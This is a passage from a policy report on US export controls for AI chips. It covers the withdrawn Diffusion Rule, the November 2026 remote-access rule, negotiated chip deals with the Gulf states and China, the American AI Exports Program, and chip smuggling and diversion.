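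The quotas were unlikely to push many buyers to China in 2025 because Huawei had few chips to spare. The danger was in later years, because BIS set no quotas beyond 2027. A government planning a data center with a 15-year life could not know what it would be allowed to install, which gave it a reason to support a second supplier even while American chips were far better.

### Withdrawal without enforcement

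Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Just before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The decision came amid protests from industry and American partners, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

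BIS also issued guidance that month warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American export rules, and that companies could face consequences for letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The government thus continued to discourage dealings with China while dropping the general duties on everyone else.

The rule's withdrawal only partly supports the spread argument, which needs a case where a government drops security terms because of competition. Some critics feared losing customers to China, but there were also protests about rankings and paperwork, which are a different cause from a rival's better offer. Because the government withdrew the rule before compliance began, nobody learned whether buyers would have accepted the duties or gone elsewhere.

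The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained the security guidelines for validated end users. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts were still valid, because some restated older BIS guidance.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect. According to the agency's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council both ordered the rule and wrote it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as evidence of a split within the government. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said they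 had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The control mainly targets computing power rented to companies with headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5. A supplier needs a licence when it knows that a data center will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between buildings. Holland & Knight explain that the control also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

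The threshold of 750 H100s is low. At 40 percent of their peak speed in a common 16-bit format, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights. BIS is therefore restricting Chinese customers' access even to amounts of computing power far too small to train a frontier model.

To show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use, the supplier must get records of the data center's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the operator does not provide them, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that starts renting above the threshold to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have until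 17 February 2027 to get one or face restrictions on future supplies.

The new rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now asserts in the rule's preamble that an older control always applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, and it advises companies that broke this control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable.

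The separate licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers diversion likely there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The exemption for American companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries if the supplier files certain reports. The exemption applies only to this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power on newly delivered chips to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight report a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

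BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the export control system. The Diffusion Rule had offered governments larger quotas for cooperating.

### Which duties survive

The two rules share a concern with China but ask very different things of everyone else.

| Duty or limit | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
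|---|---|---|
| Licence to buy chips | Worldwide, with exceptions for partners and small orders | Five added countries; any country where a data center rents above the threshold to Chinese companies; older country controls continue |
| Quantity | Quotas per country and per company | The quotas are gone |
| Guards, cybersecurity and staff vetting | Required of validated end users | No general duty |
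| Checks on customers | Partners' buyers certified that they would not rent frontier-scale training to outsiders | Suppliers must obtain records of the data center's checks for Chinese ownership or control |
| Inspection by American officials | A condition of validated status | Ended with that status |
| Closed model weights | Licence above 10²⁶ operations, with security standards for storage abroad | No licence requirement specific to weights |
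| Safeguards in the model | None | None |

The new rule appears to leave no general duty to guard data centers or weights. The old duties depended on validated status and on the exception for storing weights abroad, and Holland & Knight list both among the provisions the new rule removes. The duties in BIS's summary of the new rule concern who uses the chips and who owns the customers. BIS can still write security terms into an individual licence, so an operator in one of the five countries may have to accept some, but BIS cannot impose terms this way on a buyer that needs no licence.

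The repeal also removed the data-center program, which BIS had created three months before the Diffusion Rule. BIS could have kept the program's security review while dropping the quotas. Removing the program ended a published way for foreign operators to get more chips by protecting them better.

The Brazilian company would now need a licence for its first chip, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy 1,700 without one. An American competitor operating nearby would need no licence and would have no general duty to match the Brazilian company's security. A Kenyan operator could buy 100,000 H100s without a licence, provided it rented little or nothing to Chinese companies. An American developer could then place its best closed model in that Kenyan data center, and how well the model's weights were guarded would depend on the contract between the two companies.

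## Conditions by negotiation: chip deals with the Gulf states and China

A negotiated condition is a duty that one buyer accepts in return for a particular supply of chips. It is set out in a contract, a licence or an agreement between governments, and often only the parties know its wording. A general rule, by contrast, is public and sets the same duties for every buyer in a category. The Biden administration was already negotiating conditions in the Gulf before it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration relied on negotiation after it abandoned that rule in May 2025.

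Bargaining lets an exporter ask each buyer for as much as that buyer will accept. Suppose the American offer is worth 40 units more than the Chinese one to an Emirati company, but only 15 more to a Malaysian ministry. If a general rule lowers the value of the American offer by 30 units for every buyer, the ministry buys from China. If the rule lowers it by just under 15, both buyers choose the American offer, but the Emirati company would have accepted a much stricter rule. With separate deals, the exporter can ask for concessions worth nearly 40 units from the company and nearly 15 from the ministry. Those concessions can also be money or investment instead of security, and outsiders who cannot read the terms cannot tell which the exporter chose.

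### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in the Emirati company G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal to push back China in the Gulf, according to a New York Times report cited by GZERO Media. G42 had already promised to cut its ties to Chinese hardware suppliers because of American concerns (ABC 17 News, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*).

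The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between two private companies, which consulted both governments closely on the text. Microsoft later said the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI, and checks on customers. The companies must meet or exceed American standards in all of these areas. Microsoft's two announcements describe the agreement but do not give its wording.

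"Responsible AI" is the only item on that list that might concern how models behave or what people use them for. A promise to meet American standards means least for this item, because the United States has hundreds of pages of export law but no comparable federal code covering the behavior of AI models.

Microsoft also needed licences for its own data centers in the UAE. Under the Biden administration it built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, supplied as much newer GB300 chips. By BIS's measure of processing performance, an A100 counts for a little under a third of an H100, so the two amounts total about 26,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country 50,000 under ordinary licences through 2027.

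Microsoft says it got its early licences largely because of the work it did to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions. That is the company's own account, but it fits the leverage argument, since Microsoft spent money on security to get something Washington could withhold. Microsoft also runs these data centers itself, so it can refuse a customer or close an account regardless of what the assurance agreement requires of G42.

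### Chips for G42 and Humain

During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a partnership whose first project was a very large data center campus. According to the Commerce Department, G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to improve customer checks. The computing power was to go only to large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers.

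Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the deal with the UAE by its "strong security guarantees", while the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said such partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack", as The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) reports. The UAE also offered money. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), its ambassador in Washington described "dual investments" in both countries.

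In November 2025 the US government approved chip exports to G42 itself and to the Saudi AI company Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, but it is unclear whether that limit applies to each company or to both combined. If it applies to each, G42 could buy the equivalent of about 87,500 H200s, based on the speeds in Tom's Hardware's table. Even without Microsoft's chips, that is well above the Diffusion Rule's ordinary quota for the UAE.

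Because G42 was buying these chips for itself, Washington could threaten little after the sale except to stop future deliveries. Al Otaiba welcomed the approval in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), which also lists Emirati investments in American data centers, energy, chip factories and minerals. If Washington required these investments in return for the approval, it used some leverage that it could have used to improve security.

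Buyers also had trouble telling what the policy was. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) points out that Trump had said Nvidia's most advanced chips would stay in the United States, yet Microsoft announced its GB300 licences on 3 November. At that time, Microsoft described only the first 21,500 A100-equivalents as already in the UAE.

The Emirati terms changed again after the approvals, first loosening and then partly tightening. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of trusted partners that face fewer export restrictions. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes BIS's reasons, which were the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for American security interests. Neither reason measures how well Emirati data centers guard chips or screen tenants. Four months later, BIS's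 remote-access rule added a requirement for the UAE, with an exception for companies approved in advance.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

The US government has also bargained over sales to China, the main target of its export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to Business Today. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

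Trump argued that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, asked to see any agreement with another government behind the decision, as Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports. The licensing conditions themselves became public in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published them as a rule. They are far more detailed than anything in the Gulf announcements:

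- *Testing.* An independent American laboratory must confirm, before each shipment leaves, that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. It may test a sample.
- *Quantity.* Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since launch. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s at home, it could send one million to China. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders.
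- *Customers.* The buyer must screen its customers and keep military and intelligence users from renting the chips. The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
- *Site security.* The seller must describe how the buyer will physically protect the chips.
- *Model weights.* A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on weights trained on the chips to users missing from the licence unless BIS agrees.

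The laboratory certifies that a chip is only an H200 and does not test how AI systems behave. The buyer can still use a certified chip to train a model with no safeguards.

Read literally, the condition on weights would also restrict open publication. Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes open-weight models, would need BIS's permission to release a model trained on licensed H200s, because it cannot name everyone who might download the file. BIS did not address open publication in this rule, and elsewhere it treats published models as outside its control. The condition would also be difficult to enforce, since downloaded weights do not show which chips trained them.

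The rule relaxed the policy only for chips shipped from the United States. Shipments from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first. The government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips that meet the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, so the government can use a tariff to collect a share when the chips pass through for testing.

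### Approved and delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers asked to export, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved chips would have well over twice the combined raw speed of all the Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026.

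The Reuters report *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, published in The Straits Times, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the total, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, so the overlap does not prove that officials ignored the list each time.

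Far fewer chips seem to have arrived:

| Date | Reported deliveries of H200s to China |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | None sold, according to a Commerce Department official |
| 11 May | The committee's records list the chips as approved, not shipped |
| July | "Minimal exports", according to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler |
| November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them |

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports the February statement, and The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports Kessler's. Sales may have risen later. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia put one quarter's sales of H200s and related chips in China at $2.4 billion, which would be tens of thousands of chips even at $40,000 each.

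One analyst, Patrick Moorhead, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. If he is right, the low sales are not evidence that the American conditions were strict.

The records give some reason to doubt the screening. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called fake, though he did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that officials approved only about one chip in four. But a limit on quantity could produce the same approval rate, so the rate does not show how carefully anyone examined the buyers.

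### Why should Malaysia refuse Tencent?

The sales make it harder for Washington to explain the conditions it sets for other countries. Tencent received approval for 150,000 advanced chips inside China, but under the same January rule, BIS would apply a presumption of denial if Tencent sought H200s for its own data center in Singapore. The November rule also restricts supplies to Malaysian data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

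One reason to treat these cases differently is that the H200 is an older chip, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations remain off limits to China. Another is that officials can count chips that pass through an American laboratory but may never learn who rents computing power abroad. These reasons support licensing and strict limits on the newest chips, but they don't explain as well why a few thousand H100s in Malaysia are a danger when Chinese companies have approval for hundreds of thousands of H200s at home.

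Critics think the sales are dangerous. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Meeks and Warren reminded BIS that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern military applications", as Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* reports. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited DeepSeek's need to rely on smuggled chips as evidence that the existing controls were working.

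A Malaysian data center operator can fairly ask why it should give up its Chinese tenants when Washington has approved chip sales to Chinese companies. If the critics are right, those sales are a larger risk than the rentals Washington asks Malaysian operators to refuse. Trump argues that selling to Chinese companies weakens Huawei, and the same reasoning favors letting Malaysian data centers rent to them.

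This objection does not apply to conditions that protect a site. Guards and encryption make it harder to steal an American developer's weights from a data center in Kuala Lumpur, regardless of how many H200s Tencent owns. But in November 2026 BIS removed its general security requirements and kept the restrictions on Chinese customers, which the H200 sales undermine.

The revenue share creates another problem because the government now loses money too when it cuts off a buyer. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, the approved chips would earn the government about $5.5 billion. Other buyers may conclude that they can pay for exceptions. CNAS's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) warned of this two months before the H200 decision and urged Washington to state which security controls were not negotiable.

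The H200 decision is also better evidence for the spread argument than the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, because the president justified loosening a control by pointing to a rival's products. The evidence is still mixed, since the government also stood to earn money and replaced a near-ban with a long list of conditions.

### Tailored deals compared with a general rule

| Deal | Quantity announced or approved | Operator | Security terms | Public text |
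|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | $1.5 billion stake | Microsoft's cloud | Site security, export controls, customer checks, responsible AI | List of subjects |
| Microsoft's UAE licences | 81,900 A100-equivalents | Microsoft | "Stringent" safeguards | Company summary |
| UAE campus, May 2025 | Planned capacity of 5 gigawatts | G42 with American companies | Measures against diversion, customer checks, limits on who gets access | Government summary |
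| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, shared or each | The two buyers | Set in the licences | Short statement |
| H200s for China, 2026 | 879,868 chips approved, few known to have arrived | Chinese companies | Testing, quantity limit, customer checks, limits on passing on weights | Full rule |

Supporters of tailored deals can point to their speed. G42 got approval for its own chips six months after the campus announcement, and BIS published the H200 rule five weeks after Trump's decision. The Diffusion Rule, by comparison, stayed in the regulations for 22 months without ever applying. But negotiated deals still involve paperwork, as Nvidia's wait of more than half a year shows.

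A stronger reason to negotiate conditions is that a deal can include terms that no general rule would. BIS could require every foreign buyer to lock its server rooms, but it could hardly require each one to give its American supplier a board seat and move its main systems to that supplier's cloud. G42 did both in its deal with Microsoft, which is probably the best example of leverage in the Gulf because it gave an American company a continuing view of its partner's business.

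Secrecy is the main drawback. Export licences are normally confidential, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Mast had to use a special legal power to publish these. Without the release, few people outside the government and the companies would have known that every application gave the same low risk rating. The official announcements about G42 and Humain include no such records, so outsiders must take the strength of those security terms largely on trust.

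Other buyers also learn little from a private deal. A Kenyan company could learn from the old validated end user guidelines which locks, staff checks and records would help it get chips. It learns from the Emirati deal that large investments in the United States and a defense partnership may help, but it can offer neither. It may do better to spend its money on lobbying, or to wait for a better offer, than to hire guards.

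Congress could turn some negotiated terms into general rules. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) announced progress on a bill that would write important security requirements from the H200 rule into law. A later administration could then not trade them away in a private deal.

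## Conditions for state support: American full-stack export packages

A government can also attach conditions to its support. It might offer a cheap loan to a data center that meets a security standard, while other buyers could still purchase without the loan.

The earlier bargaining example shows how conditional support differs from a threat to withhold chips. The buyer valued the American offer at 100 and the Chinese one at 60, so a licensing floor could impose conditions that lowered the American offer's value to the buyer by up to 40. If Washington instead adds a loan guarantee worth 10, its conditions can lower that value by at most 10, because the buyer can turn down the guarantee and still get the chips. Support works better than a threat when the buyer prefers the Chinese offer. If the buyer values that offer at 105, threatening to withhold American chips achieves nothing, but the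 guarantee raises the American offer to 110 and leaves room for conditions that lower its value by up to 5.

Conditions on state support can also cover buyers who need no export licence. A Kenyan operator with no Chinese customers needs no licence, so BIS cannot attach security terms to one, but if the operator wants an American loan, the lender can still ask for guards and inspections.

### The executive order and the call for proposals

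President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. According to the Commerce Department's summary in the Federal Register, the order told the department to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for foreign markets. Other agencies were to support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. In return, the companies had to comply with export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies that already applied to them.

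The summary was part of an October 2025 request for public comments. In one of the request's 28 questions, Commerce asked what conditions "beyond those already required by law, if any" consortia should meet to get federal support. It received 238 comments. IFP answered with a list of security duties, and CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) called for national security safeguards scaled to each company's place in the AI stack.

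Commerce set out its own terms in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium offers a standing package and does not need a buyer when it applies. The package must cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers and cloud services
2. Tools for moving and labeling data
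3. The models themselves
4. Protection of the models against attack and theft
5. Applications, for example in health care or agriculture

The buyer does not have to take all five layers. A ministry could order the hardware and the models but decline the security layer, so the requirement ensures only that sellers offer it.

### Tests of nationality

The call's most exact requirements concern the technology's origin. Commerce presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model meets the requirement if an American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it, so a French open model could qualify. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its home country.

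Mondaq (2026) describes the exclusion of Chinese companies and technology as nearly total. No Chinese-controlled company may be a member, subcontractor or local partner, and the call excludes open-weight models from Chinese developers. However, a package may include some Chinese hardware if the applicant discloses it. The same restrictions apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

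These tests reduce one security risk, because a company answerable to Beijing cannot run part of the package. They do little for safeguards, because the ownership test would exclude a Chinese model however strong its safeguards and admit an American open-weight model that refuses nothing. The exclusion also binds only the sellers, so a buyer could download Kimi K3 and run it on the new American servers.

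### What an applicant has to promise

Commerce designates a package if it finds that doing so is in the national interest. It considers four grounds:

- compliance with the program's requirements;
- the potential to advance the goals of the executive order;
- national security posture, which includes export controls, end uses, end users and cybersecurity;
- the design of the cybersecurity measures and their fit with American standards.

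Applicants must describe the security measures in their package and name the standards those measures would meet. The call gives two National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publications as examples, but also accepts "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". Applicants must also identify destinations, users or technical features that might raise export control questions, and describe their compliance program. Preliminary information is enough, since a standing package may have no buyer yet.

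The call sets no requirements for model safety, so applicants need not test their models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts for misuse or report incidents. Commerce says it will interpret the five layers broadly, so a consortium could include misuse filters in the security layer, but need not. The executive order had a broader aim, quoted by CyberScoop, of spreading American "technologies, standards, and governance models" around the world.

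The call also does not set a minimum level of security beyond existing law. No single ground is decisive, and officials may weigh them differently for each proposal and market. On the program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce lists cybersecurity among the possible reasons for rejection. Its example of a poor national security posture is a criminal investigation or indictment over export controls, a standard that other applicants would easily meet.

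Commerce does not rank the proposals or limit how many it designates. A consortium with excellent security therefore cannot displace one whose security is barely acceptable, and neither has a competitive reason to offer more security.

### The guardrails IFP proposed

IFP wanted Commerce to specify baseline duties for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Small sales would stay mostly free of restrictions. IFP took many of the duties from BIS's program for validated data centers, reasoning that responsible companies already did most of what they require.

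| IFP's proposal | What the April 2026 call requires | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| A security plan covering staff, buildings and computers, with plans for incident reporting | A description of privacy and security measures and the standards they meet | Partly |
| A certificate that priority exports will serve only approved commercial uses, with no diversion to military use or surveillance | Early information on sensitive uses and users; a description of the compliance program | Partly |
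| Hardware stays at the approved site | No program rule | No |
| Prompt notice to BIS of a change of ownership, a breach or a risk of diversion | No program rule | No |
| Records of what arrived, when, and where it is | No program rule | No |
| A right for BIS to inspect sites and see records | No program rule | No |
| Stricter cybersecurity and location checks on chips for high-risk destinations | No separate tier | No |

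The gaps matter most for buyers who need no licence, like the Kenyan operator. Commerce accepted IFP's advice to make cloud services eligible, but the call omits IFP's proposals to favor them over hardware sales and to give partner governments tools to evaluate models themselves.

IFP also argued that the baseline would benefit companies commercially, because those that built in the checks from the start would face fewer delays and lower costs if export controls suddenly tightened. The controls tightened three days after Commerce named its first packages, when BIS's rule on remote access took effect. A consortium that already planned to record who owned its customers would have had less to change. However, the same rule abolished the validated data center program that IFP had used as its template.

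### The first 33 packages

Consortia submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 packages, about two months later than the timetable in its call implied. The Free Press Journal counts only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one group. They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The program is now called the American SI Exports Program.

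American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". A designated package may receive one or more of four benefits:

- introductions to foreign governments and advocacy on its behalf;
- a place at official events;
- priority when BIS reviews related licence applications;
- priority referral to federal lenders.

Commerce does not guarantee any of this support, and a designation is neither a licence nor a contract. The call for proposals describes the menu of export packages as "vetted" but gives officials no test to apply to the models. A foreign health ministry could easily take that word as assurance that the models are safe to use.

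One of the 33 packages comes from the software company Salesforce. Stan (2026) writes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the package runs on the company's cloud architecture on American infrastructure, and that its AI agents use models from Salesforce and other developers. A ban on reselling chips would be irrelevant here because the buyer receives a service. Limits on what the agents may do in a ministry's records would matter more, but neither the call nor IFP's list of guardrails contains any.

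Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for applications from "on-demand" consortia, which companies form around a specific foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the deal requires. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that both kinds of consortium can get priority licence review and finance referrals. A group selling only servers might therefore get federal help without offering a security layer. But an on-demand deal has a known buyer and often a known site, so officials can ask who will use the computing power and write conditions accordingly. They have much less to examine when they approve a standing package for all of Latin America.

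### Vague criteria or useful flexibility

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, an article in Just Security, criticizes the call for explaining its four grounds in fewer than 70 words. The call does not define the national interest, name priority countries or describe what evidence officials want. The article focuses mainly on the risk that the program will fail commercially, but vague criteria also weaken the incentive to improve security. A company cannot tell, for example, whether paying for outside monitoring of a data center would affect its designation. The old guidelines for validated end users at least listed the subjects on which BIS would judge an applicant.

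There is a good case for some flexibility. The program covers chip sellers, cloud companies and makers of farming software, and a rule about perimeter fences would be useless to most of them. Long lists of duties also favor large companies with compliance departments. Buyers' countries may have their own cybersecurity laws, which an American standard could duplicate or contradict. CNAS wanted a flexible, modular program for reasons like these.

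But CNAS also wanted Washington to *require* safeguards and adjust them to each company's role. Commerce could have done that with a few short lists. Anyone shipping thousands of chips would have had to keep location records and accept inspections, anyone hosting a closed model would have had to protect its weights, and anyone selling access to a model would have had to monitor accounts for misuse. The farming software company would have had little to do. The need for flexibility therefore doesn't explain why the call contains no list.

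### Whether the help is worth enough

Federal lenders have little money compared with the companies they hope to influence. IFP estimates that the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) and the US International Development Finance Corporation, which finances projects in developing countries, together have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. It expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Much of that presumably stays in the United States, so the gap abroad is smaller. But the two agencies must also pay for power stations, mines and roads, and EXIM's leaders have signaled that energy and minerals could take all of the bank's remaining $100 billion.

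EXIM (2026) launched ExportAI, a dedicated scheme for AI, on 21 May and promised "potentially billions in financing". The scheme, since renamed ExportSI, offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and guarantees and direct loans for longer ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) notes that the scheme ties support to technology that Commerce has approved or designated. A designation therefore makes it easier to borrow.

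EXIM advertises looser terms than its usual ones. A simple statement from the exporter replaces detailed certification of where the parts were made, and designated exports can include more foreign content. EXIM says that counting this content increases its support by over $80 million, or about a third, apparently for a sample transaction. These changes affect industrial policy more than safety, since using foreign parts such as cooling systems does not make a model easier to misuse. However, the bank's description of the scheme mentions underwriting standards and assurance of repayment but no security duties for the borrower.

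A loan could still be a good way to enforce security conditions, because it lasts for years after the chips arrive. Suppose a Kenyan operator borrows $200 million and an American guarantee cuts its interest rate by two percentage points, saving it $4 million a year. The operator would accept guards, records and inspections that cost $1 million a year, and the lender could reserve the right to demand early repayment if the operator dropped them. But the operator would not turn away customers worth $10 million a year, so support on this scale is unlikely to change whom a data center serves.

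For Microsoft, cheaper credit matters less than quick licences. Mondaq cites reported backlogs and staff departures at the Commerce Department, which make priority review attractive. The November rule probably made priority review even more valuable to companies selling chips to local owners in Malaysia or Brazil, but less so to American cloud companies, which can use the exemption there.

Government backing can also put buyers off. Just Security describes the long dispute in France over hosting the state's Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, which ended with a move to a domestic provider. If a federal label makes an offer less attractive to a wary government, some of Washington's support must go toward offsetting that effect.

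The 78 applications show that companies thought the benefits worth the paperwork. They are weak evidence that those companies would have accepted burdensome obligations, because applicants mainly had to provide descriptions. Commerce could have learned more by offering its fastest licence reviews only to packages that met IFP's baseline and counting how many applicants chose to meet it.

A Just Security article recommends that the government support a deal only if the support changes the outcome. The first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. A company that would complete such a deal anyway can refuse any condition more burdensome than the help is worth. The government has more leverage over deals that need federal money to go ahead, but the article warns that these are also the most likely to lack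 a sustainable business case.

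## Checking compliance: diverted chips and rented computing power

The leverage argument assumes that an exporter can see whether buyers keep their promises, and that it will act when they don't. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a Senate committee some reason to doubt the first assumption. He had long denied that anyone was smuggling his company's chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), but he told the committee he believed it was happening. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the smuggling occurs "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

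### Three ways around a control

Smuggling chips into a country where the exporter has forbidden them breaks any condition that the hardware stay at an approved site. It usually requires false paperwork. According to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*, Singapore charged three people in February 2025 who had allegedly named Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have been going elsewhere.

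A shell company hides who the buyer is. This defeats conditions that depend on the buyer's identity, such as quotas, ownership limits and vetting, even if the chips never leave the approved country. Smugglers also often use shell companies to place the first order.

When a company uses chips remotely, the chips and their owner can match the paperwork, so an inspector who counted the chips would find nothing wrong. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat spent about $100 million on 32 server racks holding roughly 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI company from Shanghai. ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that this broke no American law at the time.

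| Route | Condition it defeats | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | The chips stay in an approved place | Location checks, inspections |
| Resale through a shell company | The buyer is the company named in the licence | Ownership records, suppliers' sales records |
| Remote access | Only approved customers use the computing power | The data center's customer records |

### How many chips reach China illegally

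US officials estimated in mid-2025 that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, does not explain how they reached that figure. Bloomberg also reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found Chinese plans to install about 115,000 restricted chips, mostly in Xinjiang. Companies still hoped to get those chips, and people familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle so many.

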